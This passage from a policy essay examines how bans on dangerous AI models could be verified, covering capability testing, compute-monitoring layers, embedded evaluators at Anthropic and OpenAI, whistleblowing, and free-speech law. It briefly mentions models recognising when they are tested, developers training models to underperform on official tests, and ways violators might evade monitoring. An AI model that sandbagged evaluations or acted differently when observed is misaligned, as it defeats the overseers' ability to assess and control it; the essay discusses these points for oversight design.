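Demanding confident evidence is also a problem when the feared event is very rare. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a pandemic. It would have a 99% chance of causing no pandemic in its first ten years, so regulators could learn almost nothing from a good safety record. They would have to rely on laboratory trials and tests of the model itself. The commentary's author accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and ask developers to explain their decisions. That is close to Amodei's proposal, but the two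 would probably disagree about what to do when the tests were inconclusive. Amodei worries more about a model that nobody can withdraw, and the commentary's author about keeping a useful technology from everyone because of a risk that may not exist.

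## Can a ban be written and checked so that closing a model does not hide it?

Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model would remove one reason for keeping weights private, because a closed model would have to pass the same tests as an open one. But the authorities would need to know that the developer had submitted the right model and disclosed any others, and that the tests were good enough.

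### The same tests for open and closed models

To treat open and closed models equally, testers would have to examine the weights with the provider's filters off and fine-tuning allowed, whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights. Regulators could still consider the filters when deciding whether the developer could sell access. Özcan and colleagues worry about the opposite inequality, in which European regulators examine closed models rigorously while similar open ones get little oversight.

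To cover models that are only used internally, a ban would have to require tests before a developer's own staff start using a new model. In December 2026, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use newly trained frontier models, so such a delay is at least practical.

A harder problem is that nobody can prove a model lacks an ability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes putting an upper bound on a model's capabilities as "not currently feasible". A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or tools. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, its true success rate with that prompt and those tools is probably below 1%, but the testers still know little about what it could do after a month of fine-tuning. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the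 paper treats test results as grounds for further investigation, not definitive evidence.

Lawmakers could avoid this problem by defining a violation as showing the banned capability on a named set of tests, with a fixed budget for fine-tuning, rather than as having the capability at all. A developer whose model didn't show the capability on those tests would not be punished if someone found a better prompt two years later, and regulators could add that prompt to the tests for future models. This would remove much of the legal risk of publishing. However, some dangerous models would be legal, and developers might train models to underperform on the official tests.

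*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points towards a stricter rule for models that could automate AI research, under which chips may run only approved models. A developer would then need approval for an open model before anyone could lawfully run it on those chips. If approval were slow or expensive, small developers might stop publishing for that reason alone.

Inspectors must also know that the model they test is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The developer would use this environment for both testing and ordinary work, so inspectors could check that the weights were the same in each. Existing chips may not withstand a government's hackers.

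Testing open and closed models equally would narrow the gap in detection between them for models that developers declare. It would also give the public some evidence if regulators published the results. It would not cover a secret military program, since a government that hides a model will not submit it for testing.

### Monitoring large computing projects

Inspectors can look for undeclared models by monitoring the chips that train them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could do this for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that owners had described their declared work accurately, and rule out undeclared work on spare chips in known data centres or in hidden data centres.

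The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a violator who defeated one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
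| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total work, and secure computers check samples of it | Technical problems remain, and the checks probably need separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations privately | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
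| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensor layer works like an audit. The owner of a data centre declares every job its chips have run. Inspectors re-run random pieces of those jobs on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They add up the computing time the verified jobs needed and compare it with the chips' total capacity.

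Suppose a data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time over 90 days. That leaves about 1.1 million chip-hours unaccounted for. At a typical training speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, someone could have used those hours for about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is less than 2% of the 10^26 threshold used in several laws and drafts, so the inspectors could rule out a training run at the threshold.

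Monitoring large-scale training could not rule out fine-tuning, which can need far less computing power, or perhaps the kind of later training that made GLM-5.3 better at hacking. It therefore suits a cap on training better than a ban on one specific ability, which a developer might add to a lawful model with little computing power.

The layers that depend on people could begin soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for unfinished technology. For example, inspectors could count chips, install cameras, or restrict the connections between groups of 128 chips so that each group could run a model to answer users' questions but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

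This kind of monitoring would considerably narrow the detection gap for large projects, because inspectors would examine the training itself, whether or not the developer published the result. But it would replace little of the lost public evidence, because the systems would keep models, data and code confidential. States would probably refuse monitoring without that confidentiality. The devices would be useless against a secret military data centre until someone found the building or noticed the missing chips.

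### Checking research as well as training

Developers can also make models more capable through better methods, many of which they can test on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore looks at how inspectors might check a ban on certain kinds of research.

For known AI companies, the paper favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and tell inspectors only that a program contained a prohibited method, without revealing how the rest of it worked. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Full-time auditors could work alongside the system, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper option is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that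 no banned research is under way, but a company determined to violate the ban would find five people willing to sign.

The paper also recommends reviewing the methods used on large monitored clusters. A secret group might develop a better training method on a few hidden chips but then need thousands more to build a powerful model with it. If the group rented those chips from a monitored data centre, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method in the code.

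That would fail if the group had a large secret data centre, which the paper describes as the hardest challenge. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would then be the most effective ways to detect a violation. Whistleblowing may become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people. Testing models for unexplained improvements could expose a violation only if inspectors had access to the improved model.

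### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have already examined internal-only models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But companies could impose strict conditions. METR (2026) disclosed that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

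In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR can publish its findings without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

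In November, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. People could not have learned this from downloaded weights, which do not show how fast a company works.

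METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document stated this less confidently, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

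Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and freely state its main conclusions about risk. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. By contrast, anyone with the hardware could repeat the outside tests of GLM-5.3.

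### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements in November with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work an essential condition. Apollo soon used that right. Its head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its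 Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

Transluce's role was narrow from the start. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but says the program falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised evaluators in September.

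These evaluators are studying alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They might never find out whether a model could help someone make a virus, because OpenAI has not asked them to investigate that.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. A company that feared a penalty could refuse to admit evaluators or keep them away from the relevant model. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers. A ban would need to give evaluators similar powers, including the right to report a violation to the authorities without the company's approval. It would also need to settle who pays them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled funding system.

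With such powers, evaluators could greatly narrow the detection gap at known companies. They would replace only part of the public evidence, because the public would often receive their conclusions without the underlying data. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that society cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Her objection is weaker where a test has a clear pass mark, as some tests of hacking do. A military laboratory would be very unlikely to admit any of these groups, and if its own government let them in, foreign governments would have little reason to trust the findings.

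### Rewards for whistleblowers and leniency for developers

A ban could protect and pay employees to encourage them to report violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Small fines would limit the rewards. The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a similar scheme would pay at most $300,000, less than many researchers at leading AI companies earn in a year. A fixed reward might work better. The law would also have to protect contractors and anyone else who might see a violation, not only the safety staff whom SB 53 covers.

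A ban could set lower penalties for developers who report themselves. Competition authorities do this with cartels, often waiving the fine for the first company to confess. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. A developer with a secret model usually has no partner who could report it, although it may fear that its employees will.

Leniency alone would do little to prevent deliberate concealment. In the earlier payoff example, keeping a forbidden model closed was worth 19 to the developer when the penalty was 70. The developer would gain nothing by confessing and shelving the model, even if the authorities waived the penalty. It would confess only if it could replace the model with a lawful version worth more than 19, or if it thought detection had become much more likely.

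Self-reporting should work better for accidental violations. If companies faced only a small penalty for violations they reported promptly, they would have a reason to keep testing their published models and to warn people when they found a banned ability. Publishing would also be less risky. But if the reduction were too generous, a company could sell a forbidden model for a year and then confess.

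Whistleblowers could expose a secret military program, as the Soviet defector of 1989 did, but they would risk prison or worse. The same paper suggests offering them and their families asylum. Leniency has no obvious equivalent here, because a government would not fine itself for a program it ordered.

### Staged release and access for researchers

A developer can publish a model gradually. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the smallest version in February and the largest in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Gradual release gives people time to discover problems, but the developer still ends up either publishing the weights or withholding them.

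Özcan and colleagues propose letting approved researchers download the weights of models that are too dangerous to publish but useful to science. They compare this with medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which checks who is asking for data and why. Researchers could fine-tune such a model and study its activations much as they could with public weights.

Weights shared only with approved researchers might still leak. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. If 200 research groups each had a 0.5% chance of leaking a model in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. With 20 groups, it would be about 10%. Officials faced a similar problem in the bird flu dispute.

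Özcan and colleagues also recommend a safer option, which is to let researchers work with a model in a controlled environment without downloading it. Researchers can already read and change the activations of large open models on remote computers through the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service. A developer could offer a similar service for a closed model, but the service would cost money to run, and the developer might learn what its critics were investigating.

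Giving researchers access to closed models could replace much of the evidence that open release provides about how models work internally, especially if an independent body chose the researchers. It could also make banned capabilities in closed models easier to detect if the researchers were free to report what they found. But it depends on the developer declaring the model, so it would not expose a company's hidden model or a military one.

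### Removing dangerous knowledge before publication

A developer that filtered hazardous material out of the training data might be able to publish a model lawfully and would have less reason to close it. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The models remained resistant to learning this material after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

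These models were very small by 2026 standards. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and longer retraining might restore the rest.

Developers can also try to erase knowledge from a model after training, known as unlearning, or make its weights harder to alter. Özcan and colleagues regard these methods as promising but immature. Nobody has shown that unlearning works reliably at scale and survives deliberate retraining. Özcan and colleagues also cite a study in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to other purposes.

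This remedy suits biology better than hacking. It preserves public evidence about a model's other abilities, but not about the ability the developer removed. A developer or an army could also keep a complete version for itself, and the public version would not help inspectors find it.

### Would licensing the release of weights violate free speech?

In the United States, a developer could challenge a ban on release under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts there are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before publication.

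The closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, but export rules required a licence. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

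One reply is that weights differ from source code, which people write partly for other people to read. Weights are produced by a training process, and nobody can read a terabyte of numbers. The judges in Bernstein's case limited their ruling to source code and did not decide about code only machines can read. But in *Junger*, the court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. Researchers similarly learn from weights by analysing them.

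The government could also argue that it is regulating what a model does, not what its developer expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function. Under that approach, a rule must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

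This argument seems stronger for hacking than for biology. A model that breaks into computers is acting, but one that explains how to make a virus is dangerous because of the information it gives, so a court might treat a rule against it as a restriction on content and apply a much stricter test. In 1979, a federal judge did temporarily stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so the higher courts never decided the question. American officials would face the same problem if a Chinese developer had already published an equally capable model.

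No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. A licensing system would be more likely to survive in court if it had precise criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge, which the Supreme Court required of film censors in 1965. China's simplified licences would be fast enough but would lack independent review.

This objection is weaker against a ban on development, which restricts building a model whether or not anyone publishes it, and against a testing requirement that applies equally to open and closed models. Rules that force companies to publish their findings may face a different objection, because the First Amendment also limits compelled speech. In 2024, an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. None of this would affect a foreign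 military program, because it does not plan to publish.

### What could expose a secret military program?

A government determined to hide a military model could avoid every remedy that depends on its cooperation. To find the model, its rivals would have to rely on intelligence, defectors and evidence of chips that are unaccounted for.

Satellites could reliably detect only data centres with roughly 10,000 H100 chips or more. At the training speed assumed above, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days, so a state could train a very large model in a data centre that satellites might miss. Newer chips would shorten the time, and running the finished model would take far fewer chips.

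Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for hidden buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one when it leaves the factory and check later that it is still where its owner says. This would work much better for future chips than for the many existing chips whose owners are unknown. It would also require cooperation from the countries that make chips, including any that wanted to hide their own program.

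Instead of training a model from scratch, a military could download a powerful open-weight model and fine-tune it on classified data with a small number of chips. Withholding the most capable weights would make this harder, but it would also remove the public evidence those weights provide.

Governments could still accept a ban they could not fully check if secret violations offered little advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's model, with the values used earlier, the watching state must detect one in three failed attempts at secret arming when a successful attempt is worth 50. If success is worth only 20, the deal holds even if the watching state never detects a failed attempt. But an AI model that could disable a rival's defences might be worth far more than 50.
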